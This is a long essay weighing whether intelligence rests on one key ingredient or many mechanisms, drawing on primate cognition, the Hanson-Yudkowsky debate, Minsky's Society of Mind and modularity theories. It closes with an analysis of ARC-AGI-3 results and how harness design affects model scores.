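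A further objection comes from AI. Several alternatives to the Transformer, such as Mamba and xLSTM, perform about as well as it does. If different designs perform alike given the same data and computing power, then perhaps there is no missing ingredient left to find and most of the improvement comes from scale. However, all of these networks learn by predicting text, so their similar performance could mean either that this shared principle is the right one or that they all lack the same thing.

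### What separates people from chimpanzees

A small genetic change might have added a particular ability rather than improved a general one. Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch (2002) proposed recursion, which lets us put one phrase inside another of the same kind, as in "the cat the dog chased ran off". Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) proposed an ability to reason about relations between relations, as in analogies. Michael Tomasello emphasises shared intentionality, the ability to share a goal with someone else and pursue it together. Joseph Henrich emphasises cultural learning, which lets each generation start from what earlier ones discovered.

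Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that the evidence for such accounts is confounded by general differences in information processing. A test of recursion also tests memory, because the subject must remember the outer phrase while processing the inner one, so an animal might understand the pattern but fail because it loses its place. On their theory, humans can process more information overall and share more of it among systems such as memory, attention and learning, and these differences of degree make human abilities look different in kind from those of other animals.

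An experiment by Ferrigno, Cheyette, Piantadosi and Cantlon (2020) fits this theory. The subjects learned to put brackets in a nested order, with one pair inside another, and then had to arrange combinations they hadn't practised. Young children, American adults and adults from an indigenous group in Bolivia all nested the new combinations spontaneously. Monkeys did so only after extra training, so the ability isn't unique to humans, although it came much more easily to them.

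Another result is harder to explain by capacity alone. Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave a large set of tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged about two and a half. The two groups did about equally well on tests about space, quantity and causes, but the children did far better on social tests, such as copying a solution someone showed them. If the children's only advantage were greater capacity, we would expect them to do better on both kinds of test. Defenders of the capacity theory can reply that a two-year-old's capacity is still growing, and that chimpanzees are at a disadvantage when the person to copy is a human.

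If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, chimpanzees have the same mental machinery as humans on a smaller scale, so engineers shouldn't look for a new principle in the difference between the two species. That is encouraging for people who rely on scale, but the machinery could still contain many mechanisms, since evolution could have enlarged them together.

Culture also weakens the argument from rockets, because much of what "one brain design" achieved depended on thousands of years of accumulated discoveries. No single brain invented rocketry, and somebody who grew up alone wouldn't invent farming either. Farming extended what hunter-gatherers already did, since they burned land and encouraged useful plants long before anyone planted fields. Each person still needs to be a good general learner to absorb this knowledge and add to it.

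### A few deep insights or many tools

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued at length about these issues on the blog Overcoming Bias. They continued the debate in person at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011, according to LessWrong's page on the debate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, published it as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

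Yudkowsky thought intelligence depends on a few deep insights, so a small team that had them might leave everyone else behind. One of his examples was that the modest biological changes between our ape ancestors and us had enormous results. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later assessment of the debate, quotes him as expecting that some AI would at some point become "way the hell smarter than anything else around" within weeks or hours.

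Hanson thought a mind is powerful mainly because it has many tools and a lot of knowledge. He expected many groups to improve these and share or sell their improvements, and he thought no single insight would put one group far ahead. His example was Douglas Engelbart's team, which in the 1960s built computer tools to help people, including the team itself, work better. The team invented the mouse but didn't outpace the rest of the world. Yudkowsky replied that better tools had left the team's brains unchanged, whereas an AI could improve the system that does its thinking.

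Later progress has counted against some of the views on each side. Hanson was sympathetic to Cyc, a project to type in common sense as a vast collection of facts and rules. Language models acquired far more common sense from ordinary text, using one general network instead of modules from different suppliers. But this progress took years and came from large companies with enormous amounts of data and computing power, which is closer to what Hanson expected. Judging which man predicted better is partly a matter of interpretation, and one reader of the assessment objected that Hanson would not have accepted its account of his predictions.

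By one estimate, better algorithms made training AI 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested important innovations by removing them from small models, and could account for less than a factor of ten. Other innovations in the literature added less than another factor of ten. Multiplied together, these explain a gain of less than 100 times, which leaves a factor of more than 220 unexplained.

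The same group's summary, *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes most of the gains to innovations that help more as models get larger. The main one was the switch from an older kind of network, the LSTM, to the Transformer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), also by Byrnes, explains the effect with an example. Suppose the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times greater for a 2025-sized model than for a 2018-sized one. Somebody who only made Transformers bigger during those years, with no new ideas, would seem to have improved the algorithm tenfold.

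Byrnes estimates that, apart from the Transformer, changes to the core learning algorithm have made training less than ten times more efficient since 2018. He thinks this supports the idea that researchers quickly get close to the best performance a given approach allows, and he expects the same once somebody finds the principle behind the brain. He guesses that going from the first clearly relevant results to superhuman AI would then take at most 30 person-years of research, and that one gaming graphics card might be enough to train it.

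But Byrnes's estimate leaves out training on expert-written data, reinforcement learning, longer inputs and tool use, which he puts in other categories and considers important. These look similar to Hanson's accumulating tools. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 also combined several improvements, and its final training run took 2.8 million hours of chip time, compared with 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for one of Meta's Llama models. But Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* found that the most effective of these improvements work best at scale, so this case gives some support to both sides.

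Byrnes gives a smaller example, the falling cost of training a model like GPT-2. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, and a recent program called nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes's rough guess is that better training data contributed the largest factor, 8, while cheaper hardware contributed 6, better learning algorithms 5, and fitting the software to the hardware 2.5. He expects that the brain's learning principle, by contrast, wouldn't depend on a stock of human text, but nobody can check that until someone finds the principle.

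## The view that intelligence is many mechanisms

Marvin Minsky had earlier developed a more detailed version of Hanson's idea that a mind is powerful because it has many tools. He came to it partly by building a robot. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) describes how Minsky and Seymour Papert tried in the late 1960s to make a machine with a television camera and a mechanical hand copy structures that children had built from blocks. No single method worked well even for this. For example, the robot could rarely work out an object's shape from the camera image alone, so it also needed knowledge about which objects it was likely to see. The team wrote hundreds of small programs, including See, Grasp and Move.

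Most AI researchers imagined a thinking machine differently. Allen Newell had written in 1962 that a problem solver should be "a single personality", wandering among its goals like an explorer in the countryside.

### No method works on everything

*Why People Think Computers Can't*, Minsky's 1982 essay, starts from the General Problem Solver, a program that Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in the late 1950s. The program compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference between them, and applies a method that tends to reduce differences of that kind. One of Minsky's examples is the rule that if you're on the wrong side of a door, you should go through it. The programmer lists things to try but doesn't need to know which will work.

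The program also needs advice about which situations are better than others. Minsky compares using this advice to climbing a hill in the dark by always stepping upwards. You will reach a peak, but it may be a small one, and you can't get from there to the summit without first going down. Similarly, if the woman with the wrong key had cared only about getting closer to her living room, she would never have left the front door to walk round to the back.

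Researchers have found several ways to get off the small peaks, such as planning further ahead, restating the problem and using analogies. Each helps with some problems, but nobody has found a way to reach the summit that works for all of them. People get stuck on small peaks too, and Minsky concludes that any thinker needs many methods and the ability to switch among them.

The failure to find a general method is weak evidence that none exists. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is one in theory. It considers every program that could be producing its observations, gives more weight to shorter ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. On Legg and Hutter's measure it is the most intelligent agent possible, and its definition fits on one line. But no computer can run AIXI, because the calculation would never finish. Minsky's argument is therefore best understood as a claim about thinkers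 with limited time. They need shortcuts, and a shortcut that saves time on one kind of problem usually relies on an assumption that isn't true of others.

### Three ways to recognise a three

Minsky's main example is the number three. You can recognise three objects by counting them, or by matching them against a standard set of three things and checking that nothing is left over. You can also see them as a group, such as a pair and a single one, or a square with a corner missing. Matching is useful for setting out a cup for each guest, and grouping is quick but doesn't work for forty sheep. In a revised version of the essay, Minsky writes that "our power stems from being able to shift from one trick to another".

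He contrasts this web of meanings with the chains of definitions that mathematicians use. The philosophers Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead defined five as the set of all sets with five members. Definitions of this kind led to paradoxes, and the repairs made the theory too complicated for everyday use. Each term in a chain depends only on earlier terms, so one bad definition breaks all the later ones, whereas somebody who gets stuck with one meaning in a web can try another.

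Minsky jokes that mathematicians want to get stuck. They want to be the first to know when something is wrong, so they prefer everything to collapse at once. He thinks that is good mathematics but bad psychology, and that schools make children afraid of numbers by teaching them chains of reasoning that fail if any single step does.

A web can also reveal mistakes. If counting gives three and matching gives four, something has gone wrong, but only a person who expects the two methods to agree will notice. Minsky mentions that children learn only later that counting gives the same result every time. A defender of a single ingredient could say that a child might master all three methods without seeing that they are about the same thing, and that understanding consists of seeing this. Minsky would presumably call that insight one more connection in the web. The example makes a good case for having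 several methods, but it doesn't show whether something else has to unite them.

In 1965 Minsky's student Daniel Bobrow wrote a program called STUDENT that solved some algebra problems stated in English, including puzzles about family members' ages. It relied on a couple of hundred tricks, such as assuming that "is" usually means "equals", and had no representation of the link between age and time. Minsky asks whether several hundred thousand tricks might capture meaning even though several hundred do not. Searle would say that no number of them could, but he and Minsky disagree about what would count as an answer, since Minsky sees no obligation to define "understand".

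### Genius as a combination

Minsky thinks that geniuses have an unusual combination of abilities, none of them very special. They care intensely about a subject, are very good at it, are confident enough to withstand the scorn of their peers, and have common sense. Genius could be rare even if none of these traits is. If one person in ten had each trait, and the traits were independent, only one person in 10,000 would have all four.

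But Minsky also suspects that creative people have better "administrative skills" for combining what they know, and that they gained these skills by learning how to learn. He imagines children filling pails with sand. Most care only about the pail, but one might happen to become interested in how she was getting better at filling it. If that led her to a better way of learning, she could use it to find still better ones, and a small difference between her and the other children would become enormous.

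Minsky says openly that he will argue both ways. He describes learning as a growing mass of skills, not as one ability. But if that growth really happens, a single childhood accident may explain most of the difference between Einstein and his neighbours, which sounds a lot like a single ingredient. The accident would explain much less of the difference between his neighbours and a computer of 1982, which lacked the ordinary abilities that the child already had.

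### How a society of mind might work

*The Society of Mind*, Minsky's 1986 book, proposes that a mind consists of many small processes, none of them intelligent. He calls them agents, though they are much simpler than today's AI agents built from language models. Section 1.4, "The World of Blocks", describes a child building a tower. An agent named Builder is in control, but the job is too complicated for it alone, so it calls on other agents, including Add, which puts another block on the tower. Even that is too much for a single agent, so Add calls on others to find a block and put it in place.

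Much of the book is about how such agents could remember and cooperate. Minsky's theory of memory, in *8.1 K-Lines*, uses a kind of agent called a knowledge-line, or K-line:

1. You solve a problem, such as repairing a bicycle, and certain agents are active while you do it.
2. A K-line attaches itself to those agents.
3. Later, a similar problem activates the K-line.
4. The K-line turns the same agents back on, which puts you in a state of mind much like the earlier one.

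Kenneth Haase, a student at MIT, suggested a way to picture K-lines. If you smear your hands with red paint before you repair a bicycle, every tool you use will end up with red marks, so next time you can start by taking out all the red tools. If you use other colours for other jobs, some tools will get several colours, just as one agent can belong to several K-lines.

The paint will also mark any wrench you tried that didn't fit. Minsky admits that the theory needs a cleverer policy for such cases. But Singh, who worked at the MIT Media Lab, sees a benefit in remembering more than the solution, because false starts and unexpected discoveries are useful too. Some later programs stored the whole search that led to a solution, including the failed branches, and replayed it on new problems.

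Singh points out that K-lines do not explain how the mind finds the right memory and adapts it. A flat tyre easily reminds you of the last flat tyre. It is harder to explain why a jammed lock should remind you of a jammed bicycle chain, yet connections like this are often the useful ones.

### When agents disagree

In *3.1 Conflict*, Minsky adds an agent called Wrecker, whose speciality is knocking towers down. It conflicts with Builder when Builder's next step is to make the tower taller and Wrecker's is to smash it. Minsky thinks that tiny agents know too little to negotiate, so he proposes that their conflict weakens the agent in charge of them, Play-with-Blocks. The longer the conflict lasts, the less Play-with-Blocks can suppress its rivals, Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals. If it continues, it also weakens Play, one level higher, and then Eat or Sleep may take over and the child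 stops playing.

Minsky calls this the principle of noncompromise. It prevents a deadlock without requiring any agent to understand the dispute, but it doesn't settle what the child should do about the tower. Singh describes a more constructive use of the principle, in which a managing agent responds to a conflict by bringing in a third agent that represents the problem differently.

An excerpt from the book, *Papert's Principle* (Minsky, 1988), applies this to comparing quantities. When water is poured from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one, a young child may think there is now more water because the new glass is taller. In Minsky's account, an agent called Tall gives the answer "more" and an agent called Thin gives the answer "less". An older child also has a manager called Appearance, which passes on an agent's answer when only that agent is active and gives no answer when both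 are. Another manager can then conclude that the amount is unchanged, because nobody added or removed any water.

The older child has a new way of managing knowledge that she mostly had already. She doesn't need better eyesight, and she doesn't average the two answers. Papert's principle is that some of the most crucial steps in mental growth are changes of this kind.

One agent can also use another to achieve its goal. The slides for a course on the book, MIT Media Lab's *Society of Mind* (2015), describe a tired professor whose Work agent is losing to Sleep. Work can't switch Sleep off, but it can use a fantasy about a rival to arouse Anger, which keeps the professor awake. This indirect route is safer, because someone who could turn off the need for sleep might seriously harm himself.

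### Symbols, networks and evolution

By 1991 many AI researchers either wrote symbolic programs, which use explicit facts and rules, or trained connectionist networks, which learn by adjusting the connections between simple units. Minsky complained that both groups were trying to explain intelligence as physicists explain matter, from as few assumptions as possible, and he thought biology was a better model. Singh begins his review with Minsky's claim that the brain's functions come from thousands of specialised subsystems that evolved over hundreds of millions of years.

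A symbolic program might store an apple as a list of labelled facts about its shape, colour and taste. It can reason about each fact separately but handles exceptions to its rules poorly. A network that has learned to recognise apples may cope better with an unusual one, but its knowledge is stored as numbers that no other part of the system can interpret. Minsky wanted systems with both kinds of knowledge. When you hear that Mary gave Jack a book, you may picture the scene, imagine the book's weight, recall how people usually give things, and guess at Mary's motive. If the picture doesn't help you answer a question about them, your guess about her motive might.

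Minsky also considered whether one huge network could learn all this by itself, as evolution had produced the brain through one great search. He thought such a search would take engineers far more time than they had, since evolution's search had required octillions of lives.

Language models suggest that Minsky was too pessimistic about uniform networks. They can analyse sentences and write programs, which he thought such networks would do badly, even though their designers gave them no separate symbolic part. Minsky did acknowledge that nobody knew how large a uniform network could grow before it stopped being useful. Transformers also keep earlier text available while they process later text, which partly provides the short-term memory he said networks lacked. And language models learn from human writing, so their developers didn't have to repeat the evolutionary search that produced the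 people who wrote it.

### Modules and kluges

Other researchers have divided the mind into fewer, larger parts. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that perception and language depend on modules, which work fast and automatically, each on its own kind of input. Above all, a module can't use most of what the person knows. For example, in the Müller-Lyer illusion, the arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even after you have measured them.

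Fodor thought that deciding what to believe was different from perceiving, because any piece of knowledge might turn out to be relevant. For example, scientists have found traces of ancient solar storms in tree rings, so facts about trees can matter to astronomy. Fodor concluded that this kind of thinking isn't modular, and he doubted that anyone would explain it soon. His view is therefore a mixture, with many mechanisms for perceiving the world and something else, which he couldn't describe, for thinking about it.

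Leda Cosmides, John Tooby, Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers extended the idea of modules to thinking, a position known as massive modularity. Cosmides and Tooby argued that our ancestors faced particular problems, such as avoiding poisonous food and spotting cheats, and that a specialised mechanism would usually solve each one better than a general one.

Their best-known evidence comes from a puzzle with four cards, showing D, F, 3 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, but most people overlook the 7. In another version, the rule is that beer drinkers must be over 18, and the cards are replaced by a person with a beer, a person with a cola, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old. Most people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic is the same. Cosmides attributed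 the difference to a mechanism for detecting people who take a benefit without meeting its conditions.

In 1995, however, Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto got good results with rules that had nothing to do with cheating, by wording the problem so that the cases that would break the rule stood out. This weakened the case for a module for detecting cheaters, though Sperber still believed in massive modularity.

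In *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006), Carruthers used a looser definition of a module and tried to explain flexible thinking without a central thinker. He proposed that we rehearse actions and sentences in imagination, and that many modules then process the result as if we had seen or heard it. Their responses lead to another rehearsal, so ideas from different modules can combine over several rounds. Minsky's agents are generally much smaller than these modules, and more of them are learned.

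The psychologist Gary Marcus is less impressed by how the parts work together. His *Kluge* (2008) describes the mind as a kluge, an engineer's word for a clumsy solution that does the job. Evolution can't start again from a clean design, so it adds to what is already there. For instance, a computer can retrieve a memory from an exact address, but we depend on cues and context, so you can confuse where you parked today with where you parked yesterday.

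If Marcus is right, people have many mechanisms partly because of history, and a designer who copied them all would copy their faults too. Minsky's 1991 list of such faults includes superstition, obsession and poor concentration. But he suspected that many parts of the brain exist mainly to keep other parts from going wrong in these ways. If so, it would be risky to remove mechanisms that seem unnecessary.

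### What does the choosing?

Having many methods helps only if the right one is used at the right time. The woman at the door could also have reread her lease or waited for spring. A follower of Descartes could say that choosing well takes reason, so Minsky has only moved the special ingredient into whatever chooses the method. Fodor made a similar objection to massive modularity. A mechanism for detecting cheats is useless until something recognises that a situation involves an exchange, and whatever recognises this must be able to handle every kind of situation.

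Minsky didn't want a little person in the head who does the understanding, because that person would need another one inside, like a set of nested dolls. His solution is to have no single chooser. The argument over the tower ends because a conflict weakens the agents above it. He also proposes B-brains, parts of the brain that receive their input from another part and not from the outside world. According to the book's definition in Nygren's *Glossary of Terms*, a B-brain can supervise without understanding the problem, by recognising signs of confusion or repetition. A process that could only tell whether the last five actions were the same would be enough to stop the woman turning the wrong key all night. (Minsky's later book, *The Emotion Machine*, develops such supervisors into what he calls critics and selectors.)

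A mind doesn't need to choose well among its methods if it has only a few and can easily tell when one has worked. Suppose it has ten methods, and the best one solves a problem in a minute. Trying each for a minute in turn would take at most ten minutes. With 1,000 methods, it could take nearly 17 hours. The more mechanisms a mind has, the more it needs to choose well, so this objection is most serious for theories that propose the most mechanisms.

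A program that chooses well among several methods can be simpler than the methods themselves. SATzilla, from the University of British Columbia, solves logic problems by selecting from several existing programs, none of which is the fastest on every problem. It measures features such as the number of variables, uses a statistical formula to predict how long each program would take, and runs the one with the shortest predicted time. It won several categories of an international competition in 2007. However, its developers had fitted the formula to many earlier problems, all written in the same format, whereas everyday problems such as opening a locked door don't come in a standard format with variables to count.

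Experience with more varied systems is less encouraging. In a blackboard system, specialised programs read from a shared store of partial results and write their own results to it. Singh reports that developers had serious trouble controlling what such systems did next, and that by 2003 nobody had built one with hundreds of specialists, let alone the thousands or millions that a society of mind might need. He thinks these systems need much more knowledge about when to use each piece of knowledge.

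So the critics are right that choosing is a large part of the problem, and Minsky's own emphasis on administrative skills supports them. But it can't be the only ingredient, because a system with no methods to choose from can't open a door. Skill at choosing may also be mostly specific to each kind of problem, which would make it another collection of mechanisms. For example, knowing when to stop counting and look for groups doesn't help much in deciding whether to phone a flatmate or a locksmith. It would be good evidence for a single ability if people who learned to choose well in arithmetic also became better at choosing what to do about locked doors and quarrels with friends.

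### Can a theory with so many parts be wrong?

In the prologue to *The Society of Mind*, Minsky admits that he has no tidy set of principles and blames this on the messiness of minds. He proposes to start with rough sketches, some of which may be wrong, and to discard those that no longer fit. That is a reasonable way to begin, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a supporter can add another agent whenever the existing ones don't explain how people behave.

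Singh, who admired the book, says that few people had tried to implement much of it, partly because Minsky presents the theory in fragments and leaves out many details. Newell's Soar project, an attempt to explain as much thinking as possible with a few basic mechanisms, had by then produced a series of working programs, which can be tested more directly than a sketch of a theory.

One reply is that the parts can be tested separately. Physiology has no single principle that explains the body, but claims about kidneys can still turn out to be false. The K-line theory implies that returning to an earlier state of mind should make what you learned in that state easier to use. In a 1975 experiment by Duncan Godden and Alan Baddeley, divers recalled words better in the surroundings where they had learned them, whether under water or on land. A replication published in 2021 didn't find the effect.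 Neither result is strong evidence for or against the whole theory, since other theories of memory make the same prediction.

Minsky's view of intelligence is that "there is no trick", only a great diversity of processes, so a system with human breadth and no specialised parts would refute it. Language models might be such a system. If disabling any piece of a model damaged all its abilities equally, that would be strong evidence against Minsky's view. If the damage were more selective, his supporters could claim that training had produced a society of mechanisms, but they should specify in advance how selective the damage must be, since almost any large network will show some unevenness.

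## Claims that today's AI lacks one particular capability

Many people in AI are more interested in what is wrong with current systems than in how many parts a finished mind would have. They often point to one capability that people have and language models lack. Such claims are compatible with Minsky's view of minds. We can test their predictions within a few years, and some of the claims are already old enough to check.

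### Four candidates and a longer list

François Chollet proposed that the missing capability is fluid skill acquisition, the ability to pick up a new skill from little experience. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* similarly defines AGI as a system that can learn every skill people can learn, as efficiently as they do. Chollet thought language models mostly retrieve and recombine patterns they stored during training. If so, they should do well on hard exams that resemble their training text and badly on easy puzzles that don't, and making them larger shouldn't help much.

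Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks the missing capability is a world model, an internal account of how an environment works that an agent uses to predict the effects of its actions. In a 2022 position paper, he described common sense as a collection of such models, which an agent can use to judge "what is likely, what is plausible, and what is impossible". He often says that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours because she already knows how objects move. LeCun doubts that a network can learn this mainly from text, so he expects language models to keep failing at physical tasks and at planning that depends on predicting consequences.

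LeCun doesn't think a world model would be enough, however. The design in his paper has six modules, one each for perceiving, predicting, measuring how bad a situation is, choosing actions, holding recent information, and configuring the other modules for the task at hand. He thinks intelligence needs many mechanisms and that one of them, the world model, is the bottleneck.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel emphasises continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without the loss of earlier skills. In a June 2025 essay he complained that "LLMs don't get better over time the way a human would". He imagines a saxophone teacher who gives each child one try, sends her away when she makes a mistake, and writes instructions for the next child. No child would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became. Patel thinks we treat language models similarly,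 because a user can improve the instructions but can't give the model practice. He predicted that language models would be disappointing employees until someone solved this problem, and much more valuable soon afterwards. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, considers generalisation the basic problem. "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people," he told Patel in November 2025. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. We would expect a student who does nearly as well after 100 hours to have the better career. Poor generalisation would explain why a model can do well on difficult tests but introduce a second bug when asked to fix the first, then bring back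 the first when asked to fix the second. Sutskever expected existing methods to keep improving for a while and then stall.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said in interviews that today's AI lacks several capabilities, including continual learning, long-term planning and consistency. A model may be inconsistent in that it solves olympiad problems but still makes elementary mistakes. He also doubts that present systems can come up with truly original ideas. As one test, he suggests training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it discovers general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. But he has said that one or two more breakthroughs might be enough, so he doesn't assume that every gap needs its own solution.

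The proposed missing capabilities overlap. If a system generalised as well as people do, it would also learn new skills from less experience, and a good world model would help it do both. (Byrnes also thinks language models lack something, but he means a learning principle that would produce many of these capabilities at once.) The overlap makes it hard to tell from a failure which capability is missing, as shown by the ARC-AGI puzzles, which Chollet designed to test his own candidate.

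### What the puzzles measure

In the first version, ARC-AGI-1 from 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. You work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. The puzzles require little knowledge beyond basic ideas about objects, numbers and shapes. In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 5% of them. That December an early version of its o3 model, which reasoned at length before answering, solved about 76%, and Chollet accepted that the model could adapt to tasks it had not seen.

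ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules. A puzzle may combine several rules, or use one that changes with the context. ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved. The released version of o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, which suggested that its success on ARC-AGI-1 had been rather narrow. But ARC Prize recorded 92.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026.

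ARC-AGI-3 uses small video games with no instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, takes an action, and sees what changes. In one game, black pieces move together with their reflections on the other side of a line, and the player has to cover all the yellow targets. In a later level, the line can move too. According to ARC Prize, the games test four abilities: exploring, modelling how the environment works, setting goals, and planning. They therefore test the capability LeCun considers missing as well as the one Chollet does.

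The score depends on how many actions a player needs. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent matching the baseline gets 100% for the level. It gets up to 115% if it uses fewer actions, less than 100% if it uses more, and nothing if it doesn't finish. Later levels count for more, and an agent can't make up for unfinished levels by being quick on the others.

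A typical person would score well below 100% on ARC-AGI-3, because most people are slow on some levels or fail to finish them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the 25 public games.

ARC Prize measures the main ARC-AGI-3 results on games it doesn't publish. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, according to figures ARC Prize revised in April. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with what ARC Prize calls its Standard harness and 99.9% with a different harness on the same day.

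### One model, two harnesses

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can write notes and carry them forward, but it has to decide what to write down. In July, OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out from them why it had made those moves. The harness also dropped the oldest parts of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters.

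OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products: one keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, compaction, replaces a long history with a summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect.

ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness has both of these features. With it, Astra scored 99.9% at "high" reasoning effort and cost $18,817. At the same level on the Standard harness, it scored 54.8% and cost $40,705. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result on the Standard harness. There should be little private reasoning to keep at that setting, so most of the gain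 probably came from how the harness handled the history, though ARC Prize didn't test the two features separately.

On the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. Many news reports, including The Next Web's by its own admission, instead compared Sol's score with the 99.9% Astra achieved on a different harness. The improvement on the Standard harness is still large, and it shows that a better model can partly make up for a poor memory. Astra's notes were unusually precise. It invented a shorthand for each game, and one note listed the order in which to lengthen and shorten several moving parts.

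ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness, and says the two harnesses test different things. That is reasonable, but a good part of GPT-5.6 Sol's problem on the Standard harness was that it couldn't remember what it had already worked out. The low scores on that harness were easy to misread as evidence that language models couldn't learn an unfamiliar game.

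### What VISTA, Schema and OPINE-World add

Researchers have also built more elaborate harnesses and reported results on the 25 public games. VISTA, from a group at MIT, shows the model pictures of the game instead of the grid of numbers that the official harness supplies. It stores every picture, and the model can call up earlier ones, enlarge part of a picture, or ask for the exact colour of a cell. With VISTA, Claude Opus 5 scored 100% and finished all 25 games in 7,302 actions, compared with 17,135 for the human baseline. Han and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, adding the features one at a time, so each row below includes everything in the rows above it.

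| What GPT-5.6 Sol had | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Official harness, with each frame as text | 13.33 |
| Pictures in place of text | 47.32 |
| More actions and time | 51.66 |
| One continuous conversation, with compaction | 65.82 |
| Two files for its own notes | 70.05 |
| Stored pictures that it can call up and enlarge | 94.10 |
| Exact colours | 99.00 |

Adding pictures initially raised the score by 34 points, but when Han and colleagues replaced the pictures with text in the complete harness, the score stayed about the same. A feature's effect evidently depends on which other features are present. A text frame takes up about 4,000 tokens and a picture only about 308, so pictures may have helped at first mainly by leaving more room for the history.

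Schema and OPINE-World both have the model write a program that simulates the game. The model can then try out a plan in the program without using any actions in the real game. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026), a study of people thinking aloud as they played, describes Schema as building executable models. Schema scores 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 98.98% with a combination of two Claude models.

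Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, combine such a program with notes in English and a table of what has happened so far. The system learns in a loop:

1. It identifies the objects on the screen and records what the last action did to each type of object.
2. It checks whether its program would have predicted the result, and repairs the program if not.
3. If the program fits the record, the system uses it to plan a route to the goal.
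4. If it can't find a route, it looks for the effects it is least sure of and tests those.

For the last step, the system estimates the probability of each effect as (c + 1)/(n + m), where c is the number of times the effect has followed the action, n is the number of times the action has been tried, and m is the number of possible effects. Suppose clicking a grey square can either change its colour or do nothing. Before any clicks, each effect gets a probability of 1/2. After eight clicks that all changed the colour, the estimates are 9/10 and 1/10, and there is little reason to click again. If four clicks changed the colour and four did nothing, both estimates are 1/2 again. The games contain no randomness, so mixed results mean the system has failed to take into account something that affects the outcome, such as the colour of a neighbouring square.

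Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.4% with OPINE-World and 1.5% without it. When Courtis and colleagues removed the table of uncertain effects, the score fell by about 20 points and the number of completed games fell from 20 to 12. In two games, the reduced system kept repeating similar moves and never tested the interaction it needed to understand. Adding random exploration didn't solve this and often disrupted good plans.

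### Separate components, or better use of one ability?

Without its table, OPINE-World still works but does worse, and the same is true of VISTA without its stored pictures. Someone who favours many mechanisms can argue that this is what we would expect of separable parts. Someone who favours a single ingredient can reply that all the reasoning happens in the model. VISTA's harness contains no other trained model and has no built-in information about the games, and Han and colleagues say that it brings out abilities the model already has.

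The most useful experiment on this question is in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026), which compared four versions of one game-playing agent, all able to run code. The first only had to keep a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain a program that simulated the game, and the third was regularly prompted to simplify that program. The fourth had to check its program by replaying everything that had happened so far.

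In the main study, with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, a better model or more reasoning effort often mattered more than the choice of version. The fourth version always came first, though sometimes narrowly, and it used much more computing. Having a program without the checks gave no clear advantage, and with GPT-5.5 it did worse than having only a written description. Each combination played each game once, so some of the smaller differences may be luck.

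Rodionov then tried GPT-5.6 Sol with the first and fourth versions. At the model's highest effort setting, the first version, which had only a written description, completed every public level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The fourth version still scored higher, and it also completed every level at a lower effort setting. The added parts helped, but a good enough model could finish the games without them.

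This could mean that a single general ability had become strong enough to make the extra parts unnecessary. Or the stronger model might have been doing the work of those parts internally. The scores are the same either way, so we would have to look inside the model to tell which is true.

Memory is better evidence for separate components. Astra was a much stronger model than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still gained 37 points from a harness that remembered more. This is consistent with what Han and colleagues say about existing abilities, because a model with more memory still uses the reasoning it already had. But memory does a job that reasoning can't do. Good memory isn't sufficient either, since the smaller open-weight model GLM-5.3 Flash scored only 66.93% with VISTA.

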